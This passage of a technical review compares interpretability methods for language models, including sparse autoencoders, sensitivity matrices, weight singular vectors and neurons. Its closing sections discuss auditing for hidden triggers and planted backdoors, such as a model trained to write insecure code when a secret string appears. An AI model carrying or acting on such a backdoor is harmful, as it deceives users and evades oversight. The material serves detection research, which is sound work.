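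In the larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that replaced each word's input vector with new noise every time the word appeared. This suggests that random networks can score well because they preserve information about which word is present, and a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random networks, most features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. The scores didn't reflect this difference. The paper argues that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, but it doesn't claim that they find nothing.

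### Pushing activations along SAE directions

If SAE directions are the features a model uses, the model should respond to them more strongly than to other directions. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) tested this in GPT-2 Small after correcting a flaw in the earlier plateau experiment.

That experiment had moved an activation x towards another activation y, along y − x. A step 30% of the way gives 0.7x + 0.3y, which removes 30% of x as well as adding part of y, whereas a step along an SAE direction only adds to x. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim moved along y − z, the difference between two other activations, without removing any of x. Differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors with the same covariance, so most of the apparent evidence that real activations were special had come from removing part of x.

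Lee and Heimersheim then pushed activations along SAE directions that weren't active in the text, using about two million tokens. All the SAEs they tried had directions with larger effects than uniformly random ones. When they compared the SAE directions with the corrected baseline, the result depended on the type of SAE and how many latents were active at once. SAEs with fewer active latents had more influential directions, but they warn that these directions may simply be closer to the leading principal components.

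They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. This did not produce more influential directions than ordinary training, although one would expect it to. In a comparison at about 30 active latents, the basic end-to-end version had the least influential directions of all. A possible explanation is that this kind of SAE preserves the predictions by using parts of activation space that the model normally leaves empty.

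A 2026 experiment provided a better reference point by including directions with a known meaning. It compared three kinds of direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B:

- **Contrastive directions**, from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female. Each came from two sets of thirty matched prompts.
- **SAE directions**, using the ten features most active on each prompt.
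- **Random directions**, using differences between activations on random web text.

The researchers rotated activations at an early layer and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. In all three models, the contrastive directions ended the plateau at much smaller angles than the random ones. The SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones, as did SAE features picked at random and features active on the opposite kind of prompt, such as Mandarin features on English text. The result held when they measured KL divergence, let the activation's length change, or started from a later layer.

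This counts against SAE directions as the units of the model's computation, but the contrastive directions had some advantages. Switching from English to Mandarin should change almost every next token, while a typical SAE feature is much narrower. A contrastive direction also points towards a group of activations that real text produces. A fairer test would use contrastive directions for concepts as narrow as the SAE features.

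### Why SAE directions can pass one test and fail another

In the superellipse test, SAE directions had a mean exponent of 2.28, clearly above the value of about 2 for random directions. This need not contradict the 2026 experiment, which measured how far an activation must move before the model responds. The exponent only compares directions with their own mixtures, regardless of how far the activation must move along each one.

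For example, suppose the plateau ends at a distance of 4 along a contrastive direction, and at 10 along both SAE and random directions. Along an equal mixture of two SAE directions, with an exponent of 2.28, it ends at 10.43, compared with 10.05 for a mixture of two random directions, with an exponent of 2.03. The SAE directions are then no more sensitive than random ones, but the plateau still ends slightly sooner along them than along their mixtures.

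SAE directions may be rough versions of real features, or real features with small effects. Either explanation fits both results. In either case, a search for the most sensitive directions would probably miss them, because sensitivity wouldn't distinguish them from the much larger number of random directions that are equally sensitive.

### How tightly a feature constrains the weights

An exploratory study of GPT-2 Small separated SAE features from random directions almost perfectly. It changed the network's weights rather than its activations, and measured how much a feature depended on those weights.

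The study used the local learning coefficient, which measures how many nearby weight settings work about as well as the current one. If the volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, the coefficient is λ. Suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂² and no other weights affect it. The values of w₁ and w₂ that keep the loss below ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. With k squared terms instead of two, λ is k/2. A loss of w⁴ has a λ of ¼, although its second derivative is zero at the minimum. The coefficient counts constrained directions, much as the rank of a sensitivity matrix does, but it also includes effects beyond the second derivative.

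For each direction, the researchers defined a feature as the activation's reading along it, ignoring readings below one standard deviation. They used the change in this feature as the loss, so a high coefficient meant that the network had to set many weights precisely to compute the feature. The coefficient averaged 60.7 for 500 SAE features and 21.9 for 500 random directions. A single cutoff on the coefficient misclassified only 0.4% of the directions.

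Measuring the feature's effect on the model's output worked less well. The averages were 52.7 and 47.8, and the best cutoff misclassified 8.5%. A much simpler method did nearly as well as the best version, with an error of 1%. It replaced each feature with its average value on the 16 inputs where the feature was most active and measured the change in the predictions.

These results are compatible with the weak response to pushes along SAE directions. The most successful coefficient depends on how earlier layers compute a feature, which a push at a later layer doesn't test. The simpler method removes a feature from inputs where it is unusually strong, while Lee and Heimersheim mostly added features to inputs where they were absent.

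But the random directions in this study seem not to have been adjusted for the covariance of activations, and Lee and Heimersheim's results show that this makes the comparison too easy. One reader also asked whether an average of several SAE features would score as highly as a single one. If it did, the coefficient would only show that SAE features lie in an important part of activation space.

### Using sensitivity to rank SAE features

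A researcher who already has an SAE can also use the sensitivity matrix G to predict how much the model's output depends on each SAE latent. Removing a latent with value z and decoder direction d changes the activation by −zd, so the predicted KL divergence is ½z² dᵀGd.

In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 6 and 0.02, suppose one latent has a value of 0.1 along the stiff neuron and another has a value of 1 along the sloppy neuron. The second latent is ten times as active, but removing it should change the output by only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.03 for the first.

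Picozzi tested this prediction on an SAE for Pythia-410M, with 303 removals of 57 features. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual KL divergence was 0.997. Ranking the removals by latent size alone gave a correlation of 0.896, so most of the agreement came from how active a feature was, and the rest came from the matrix.

He also used the matrix to predict how selective each removal would be, meaning what share of the total change in probability would fall on a few tokens chosen in advance. The correlation was 0.935, against 0.506 for attribution patching, a common shortcut that multiplies an activation by a gradient. Attribution patching was much better at predicting the size of the effect on those tokens, with a correlation of 0.987 against 0.525 for the matrix, so a researcher would want both measures.

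These results are useful to anyone with thousands of SAE features to examine. They show that the formula works for steps of the size an SAE feature typically takes in this model, but they don't test whether the features are the right ones.

### Building sensitivity into an SAE

An ordinary SAE's loss doesn't measure sensitivity. In the two-latent example, leaving out the more active latent adds 1 to the squared error and leaving out the other adds only 0.01, although leaving out the less active one would change the output three times as much. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch between the SAE's loss and the pullback metric, and leaves building SAEs that take the metric into account to future work.

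Picozzi reports an improvement to dictionary learning that might look like such an SAE. He added artificial features to real activations, trained SAEs on the result and compared the SAEs' directions with the added features. Changing the geometry of the decoder's training steps raised the average cosine from 0.167 to 0.480 and the share of latents that were ever active from 22% to 62%.

However, this correction uses the second moments of the SAE's latents, which describe how strongly the latents activate and how often they activate together. It doesn't use the sensitivity of the model's output, so it isn't evidence that stiff directions help find features. An average cosine of 0.48 is also well below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match.

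Noroozi and colleagues used output sensitivity to filter activations, keeping only the part of each activation that lies in the stiffest directions of the averaged Jacobian. They tested the result with probes, simple classifiers that had to recognise a property of a text using between one and 32 numbers. Before training any SAE, they compared probes on the original activations of Gemma-2-2B with probes on the filtered ones.

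On the 36 tasks of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, filtering improved accuracy at both layers and with all four cutoffs tested. On a broader collection of 113 datasets, it made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. Removing the sloppy directions therefore seems to make some information easier to read from a few neurons. A comparison with a random subspace of the same size would help show how much of the gain comes from sensitivity.

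Most of the gain disappeared once they trained SAEs. They used a new design in which each latent has the same direction for encoding and decoding, after a learned linear transformation. On SAEBench, this design beat the existing SAEs with or without filtering. Filtering consistently improved the results further only at layer 12 with 80 active latents. On the broader collection, the new SAEs were only slightly better than the existing ones, and filtering again made little difference.

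The sloppy directions also affected the model's predictions, though only a little on average. Noroozi and colleagues measured performance on a scale where deleting the whole activation scores 0% and leaving it alone scores 100%. Removing only the sloppiest third of the directions (768 of 2,304) gave 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. When they added these directions back unchanged to an SAE's reconstruction of the rest, the score was 99%.

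### Practical differences

The table compares the eigenvectors of a sensitivity matrix with the directions of an ordinary SAE.

| | Eigenvectors | SAE directions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most one per dimension for each matrix | As many as the researcher chooses, often tens of thousands |
| Angles between them | Always 90 degrees | Any angle |
| Labelled examples needed to find them | None | None |
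| When a direction is active | No natural cutoff | The encoder sets most latents to zero |
| Main cost | Derivatives at every input studied | One long training run per layer |
| Rare features | Can appear if a suitable prompt evokes them | Need enough examples in the training text |

An SAE can use any number of directions, which helps it deal with superposition, but that number isn't a count of the model's concepts. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time. With six evenly spaced directions, the worst error is half the circle's radius. With 36, it is about 9% of the radius, so the SAE could reduce its error by using 36 latents for one concept. Zaher and colleagues found evidence of this kind of problem in artificial data, where the error remaining with the largest dictionaries depended on how curved the data were.

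Neither method needs labels to find its directions, but someone still has to work out what they mean. This is easier for an SAE because each latent is inactive on most text, so a researcher can look for what the active examples have in common. An eigenvector is harder to interpret because almost every activation has some component along it, and its sign is arbitrary. Contrastive directions avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the concept in advance, but for the same reason they can't reveal a concept nobody thought of.

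The computation each method needs depends on how many inputs a researcher wants to study. An SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B has about 1.1 billion weights to train, but afterwards it can process each new activation with a single matrix multiplication. An averaged Jacobian for the same model has only about 17 million entries and can also be reused. Noroozi and colleagues estimated theirs from at most 64,000 tokens, compared with 28.7 million to train each SAE. A separate sensitivity matrix for each input takes much more computation, and the researcher then has to decide which eigenvectors from different inputs represent the same feature. One way would be to learn a dictionary of those eigenvectors, which would make the method more like an SAE.

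Rare features are difficult for both methods. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the latents that were active least often were missing from autoencoders trained with other seeds. A sensitivity matrix needs only one prompt that triggers the rare behaviour, but the researcher has to know which prompt to use. On other prompts, the plateau may hide the feature.

### What an overlap test would need

One way to compare the methods is to find the SAE decoder direction closest to each leading eigenvector. A close match would be encouraging because the methods use different information. If the directions differ, either method could be wrong, so the result would be harder to interpret.

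The test needs a good baseline because the best match among many directions can have a high cosine by chance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.07, ignoring sign, with its best match among 65,536 other random directions. If all these directions lay in the same 50-dimensional subspace, that cosine would be about 0.57. Both the variance of activations and the network's sensitivity differ greatly between directions, so the appropriate baseline could be anywhere between these values.

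Random directions with the same covariance as real activations would be a better control than uniformly random ones. Li's experiments suggest some stricter controls. One is an SAE trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. This data should have the same principal components but no sparse features to find, so any overlap with the SAE's directions would come from covariance alone. Another is an SAE whose decoder directions stay random while the rest of it is trained. Repeating the comparison in an untrained network would show how much overlap comes from the architecture and the input text.

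Picozzi's comparison of eigenvectors between different model families shows how much a control can matter. He compared how the eigenvectors changed token probabilities. Much of the overlap arose because the models gave high probabilities to the same tokens. Only about 9% of the overlap remained after he subtracted what would be expected from random directions that changed each token by the same amount.

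Training a second SAE on the same layer with a different seed would give a realistic upper target for the fraction of SAE features that eigenvectors match. If the two SAEs share only 30% of their features, it would be unreasonable to expect eigenvectors to match more than 30%.

An eigenvector can have a high cosine with a feature without being a feature itself. In Levine's pentagon, the stiffest direction is a mixture of two neighbouring features, but its cosine with each is 0.81, above the usual threshold of 0.7. A careful test would therefore also check whether each eigenvector has one close match or several.

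The test should also compare what the directions do. Li gives a formula for the difference between removing two features at the layer where they occur, relative to the effect of removing the first:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activity across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the features have identical directions and equal strength but ρ is 0.5, the error is 1, the same as removing nothing. Meeting Li's limit of 0.25 in that case would require a ρ of at least 0.875.

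An eigenvector would usually fail this test even if its direction were exactly right, because activations have a nonzero projection onto it at almost every token, while an SAE latent is zero at most tokens. A fairer test would use only the tokens where the latent is active. The researcher could remove the latent's contribution, separately remove the same amount along the eigenvector, and check whether the model's predictions change in the same way.

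## How much data does the approach still need?

Searching for stiff directions takes far less data than training a sparse autoencoder, but in a language model it usually still needs at least one real prompt. Only methods that analyze a fixed part of the network, such as one weight matrix or one neuron, need no input. The table orders the main methods by how much input they use to find or test a direction, and gives the usual way to work out what the direction means.

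| Method | Input | Usual way to name a direction |
|---|---|---|
| SeFa, in image generators | None | Look at the edited images |
| Singular vectors of a weight matrix | None | List the tokens it makes more likely |
| Single neurons | None | Read texts on which the neuron is active |
| Sensitivity matrix at one activation | One prompt | List the tokens it makes more likely |
| MELBO and deep causal transcoding | One prompt | Steer the model and read what it writes |
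| Superellipse test | 30 short prompts | None, since it tests existing candidates |
| Jacobian lens | 1,000 prompts | Each direction already belongs to a token |
| Sparse autoencoder | 28.7 million tokens in Noroozi and colleagues' experiments | Read texts on which the latent is active |

The 1,000 prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* total 128,000 tokens, less than 0.5% of the text in the SAE example. They also serve a different purpose, because each prompt only provides a point at which to compute a derivative.

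### Why a Jacobian needs a starting point

A derivative describes how a function changes at a particular point. A linear function such as 3x has the same slope everywhere, but x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 5. The derivatives of a layer that multiplies two neurons, a and b, also depend on the point. When a is 5 and b is 0, a small change in b affects the product and a small change in a doesn't. When a is 0 and b is 5, only a small change in a affects it.

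A transformer has a Jacobian only at a particular set of activations, called the base point. Attention makes each token's activation depend on earlier tokens, so in practice the base point is a whole prompt. SeFa needed no base point because it used only the first, linear step of an image generator.

Artificial activations are poor substitutes for activations from real text. Setting activations to zero works badly because RMSNorm divides by the activation's length, so a small step from zero has an enormous effect. At random activations of normal length, the Jacobian can leave out the effects of neurons that real text would turn on. Suppose a neuron turns on when the reading along some feature exceeds 2, and activations have length 10 in a 4,096-dimensional space. On text where the feature is strongly active, the reading might be 8, so the neuron is on and the Jacobian includes its effect.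 At a random activation, the reading is typically about 0.16, and the threshold is almost 13 times as large. The neuron is therefore off at practically every random base point, and the Jacobian there omits its effect.

Even random activations with a realistic mean and covariance lacked the plateaus that surround real activations in GPT-2. Random tokens are somewhat better because the network computes the resulting activations itself, but they are unlikely to activate a feature for irony or legal argument.

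### Text that the model writes itself

A researcher can also get base points from text the language model generates. They run that text back through the network and compute the derivatives at those points. Generating a few hundred thousand tokens takes little time, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a corpus. Skierś and colleagues similarly generated 10,000 images with the diffusion model they were studying.

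This would work for finding common features, but it would miss features that respond to text the model reads but hardly ever writes. For example, users send chat models a lot of misspelt and garbled text, which the models rarely produce.

Hidden triggers are a harder case. If a trigger phrase appears in one sampled document in a million, a set of 10,000 documents has only a 1% chance of containing it. The rate could be much lower than that, because fine-tuning often trains a model only on its answers. The model can then learn to respond to a trigger in the user's message without becoming more likely to generate the trigger itself.

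### Singular vectors of weight matrices

A weight matrix is linear, so it has the same singular vectors for every input. In an attention head, the value-output matrix determines what the head copies from one token to another. Each pair of its singular vectors consists of a direction the head reads and a direction it writes. Multiplying the written direction by the unembedding gives a list of the tokens it favours, without running the model.

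A 2022 informal study of GPT-2 Medium found that many of these lists had a clear theme. One attention head in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with words about fire at one end and ice at the other. The researchers also spent about six hours labelling 960 singular vectors of the MLP input weights by hand. They judged 70 to 80% of the top 50 vectors in later layers to be interpretable, but judged most of those in the earliest layers uninterpretable.

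Random matrices produced no themes, so the trained weights matter. But this control doesn't test whether singular vectors work better than random mixtures of them. A head in GPT-2 Medium writes to only 64 of 1,024 dimensions, so a random mixture of its singular vectors might also produce a themed list. The directions in early layers could be meaningful even though this method names them poorly, because later layers may transform them before they reach the unembedding.

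More recently, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposed singular vectors of MLP weights as a training-free replacement for SAEs. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the weights of trained transformers with random matrices and found clear differences among both the largest and the smallest singular values. The corresponding singular vectors overlap considerably with the principal components of the activations.

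That overlap is a reason for caution, because weights, like derivatives, can reflect patterns in the training data. The leading principal components also behaved like random directions in the superellipse test, so a singular vector's match with them is weak evidence that it is a feature.

### When singular vectors should match features

The most thorough study of this question is about a different matrix in the attention head, the query-key matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its single head had to attend from tokens containing one particular feature to tokens containing another. After training, the head's query-key matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two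 features.

They also prove that the singular vector points along Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature the head looks for in a token and Σ is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the features that can appear there. When the features spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity, so the singular vector points exactly along x.

Levine's pentagon meets this condition. A head that looks for only one of the five features would have a singular vector exactly along it, even though the features overlap. (The sensitivity matrix in the earlier example gave a mixture because the output depended on two neighbouring features.)

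The condition fails with only two features, at 0 and 60 degrees. The singular vector for the first feature then lies at −30 degrees. This vector is at right angles to the second feature, so the head can avoid responding to that feature, but it is 30 degrees away from the first feature, which it is supposed to identify.

In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where a head had to look for 20 pairs of features, all 20 pairs ended up aligned with singular vectors. During training, the features that mattered to the head moved until they were nearly orthogonal to the others. This partly answers the objection that singular vectors are orthogonal and features are not, because a network may make features orthogonal where a head has to distinguish them.

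The result has some conditions:

- The features must be directions that add up to form the activation.
- Their overlaps must be limited. When Franco and colleagues fixed the features with overlaps close to the largest they had estimated in GPT-2, the average cosine with the singular vectors was still above 0.75.
- The head should use no more feature pairs than it has dimensions. Beyond that number some features have to share, although most singular vectors in the toy model still aligned.

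The pairs in the 100-feature run also differed in importance. If they had all mattered equally, the singular values could have been equal, and orthonormal mixtures of the singular vectors would then have been equally valid.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a head's attention to a token should come from the few singular vector pairs whose features are present. They looked at heads in Pythia-160M that help identify which person in a sentence receives something. Typically, one to four of a head's 64 pairs were enough to account for its attention. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few pairs.

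This is good evidence that the singular vectors of individual heads are meaningful units. It gives much less support for using stiffness to choose among them, because the pairs that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values. A search that kept only the most strongly stretched directions would have discarded those pairs. The researchers could find the directions from the weights, but they needed prompts to see which ones mattered.

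A single head may also be an easier case than a whole network. It probably uses few features, whereas the Jacobian from a middle layer to the output combines the effects of many heads and MLPs. This may be why singular vectors look more promising here than they did in the local interaction basis.

### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer can also be computed from its weights alone, but the researcher has to choose an output direction first. If none is available, Pearce and colleagues suggest arranging the layer's weights as a table with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. A singular value decomposition of this table gives a set of output directions, each with its own matrix of input interactions. The eigenvectors of those matrices are the candidate features.

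The results on handwritten digits were quite stable. When the same classifier was retrained, its top eigenvectors had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with those from the earlier run. This is a demanding test because the network itself changed, whereas the SAE comparisons mostly changed only the dictionary.

The eigenvectors can also reflect accidents of training. When no noise was added to the training images, some eigenvectors focused on a few outlying pixels. A faithful description of what a network computes includes its mistakes. This helps people find errors but makes the list of directions harder to read.

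Most existing language models don't have bilinear layers, so researchers can't apply this method to them directly. Pearce and colleagues also note that the features it finds aren't necessarily sparse, unlike those of an SAE.

### Neurons as a rival

The simplest way to get directions without data is to use the neurons in the MLPs. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the coordinates changes the layer's function. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neurons are therefore a preferred set of axes, which the residual stream doesn't have.

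Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and 4,096 residual stream dimensions, so each layer has more of these vectors than there are dimensions, which is not possible with eigenvectors.

Researchers mostly stopped using neurons as units of analysis because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained dictionaries became a popular alternative. Several recent papers challenge this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations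 separately. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

Some of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases, though the inputs otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

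Even if neurons are readable, a model may use many of them at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

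These results also don't show that the residual stream has no superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream would be good candidates for its features. The superellipse test could check this, since it needs only 30 prompts.

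### Finding a direction and naming it

A method can find a direction without data and still need a lot of data to explain it. Tigges and colleagues didn't need data to find neurons, which are already part of the network, but they used AI agents and a corpus of 10 billion tokens to describe them. The descriptions were good enough to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would be active in a given passage rather than in random text. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens to interpret what neurons write, which also requires a corpus, though a far smaller one.

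The usual way to avoid example texts is to name a direction by its output tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried this on SAE features by multiplying each decoder direction by the unembedding. They then checked whether the top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few of them. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, favoured "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

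On average, only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose themselves, but the names did predict what the features do. When they removed a feature that passed, the score of its top token changed more than when they removed a comparable feature that failed, in 88 to 100% of pairs. (The SAEs themselves had still learned from stored activations, so only the naming was free of data.)

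Many of the remaining features may have functions that no token describes. Liu and Deng found some that mainly affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. We would learn very little from the output tokens of such a feature, or from those of a stiff direction with the same role.

Models that connect images and text have an advantage here. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the value-output matrices of CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space. They described each singular vector as a combination of a few phrases from a prepared list, using an algorithm that favours phrases related to one another. One vector was described by "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another by "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

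This method needs no images, but it can only use names from the list. Its preference for related phrases also makes the descriptions look more coherent, so a coherent description is not by itself good evidence that the direction is coherent. A stronger result is that Gentile and colleagues improved CLIP's performance without retraining it, by strengthening or weakening chosen singular vectors.

### Can it find what no dataset contains?

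The most ambitious hope for data-free search is that it could reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain random string. No ordinary corpus contains the string, so an SAE has no examples to learn it from, but the model's weights must contain something that detects it.

So far, researchers have achieved only parts of this. Pearce and colleagues recovered a secret rule from the weights of a small image classifier, which answered "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear version of the classifier and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the resemblance directly. An earlier solution had required the dataset and a hint. The rule suited the method unusually well because it is almost exactly a squared projection onto one direction.

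In language models, MELBO revealed some planted responses without being given their triggers, but it didn't reveal which inputs would set them off. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also built methods that work from the weights to find some planted behaviours, including backdoors. But an auditor doesn't always have the original model, and if the behaviour arose during the main training run, there is no clean version to compare against.

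None of these results came from the eigenvectors of a sensitivity matrix. Those would probably do worse, because a plateau can hide an inactive feature. The weights don't have this problem, but they contain many candidates. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so a search that wrongly flagged 1% of them would give an auditor nearly 4,600 false alarms to check.

These directions are also the hardest to name, because no available text activates them. Generating such text might help. Using descriptions from Tigges and colleagues, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus. But those descriptions started from examples, and a random string provides much less information to guide a search than a concept such as Colorado.
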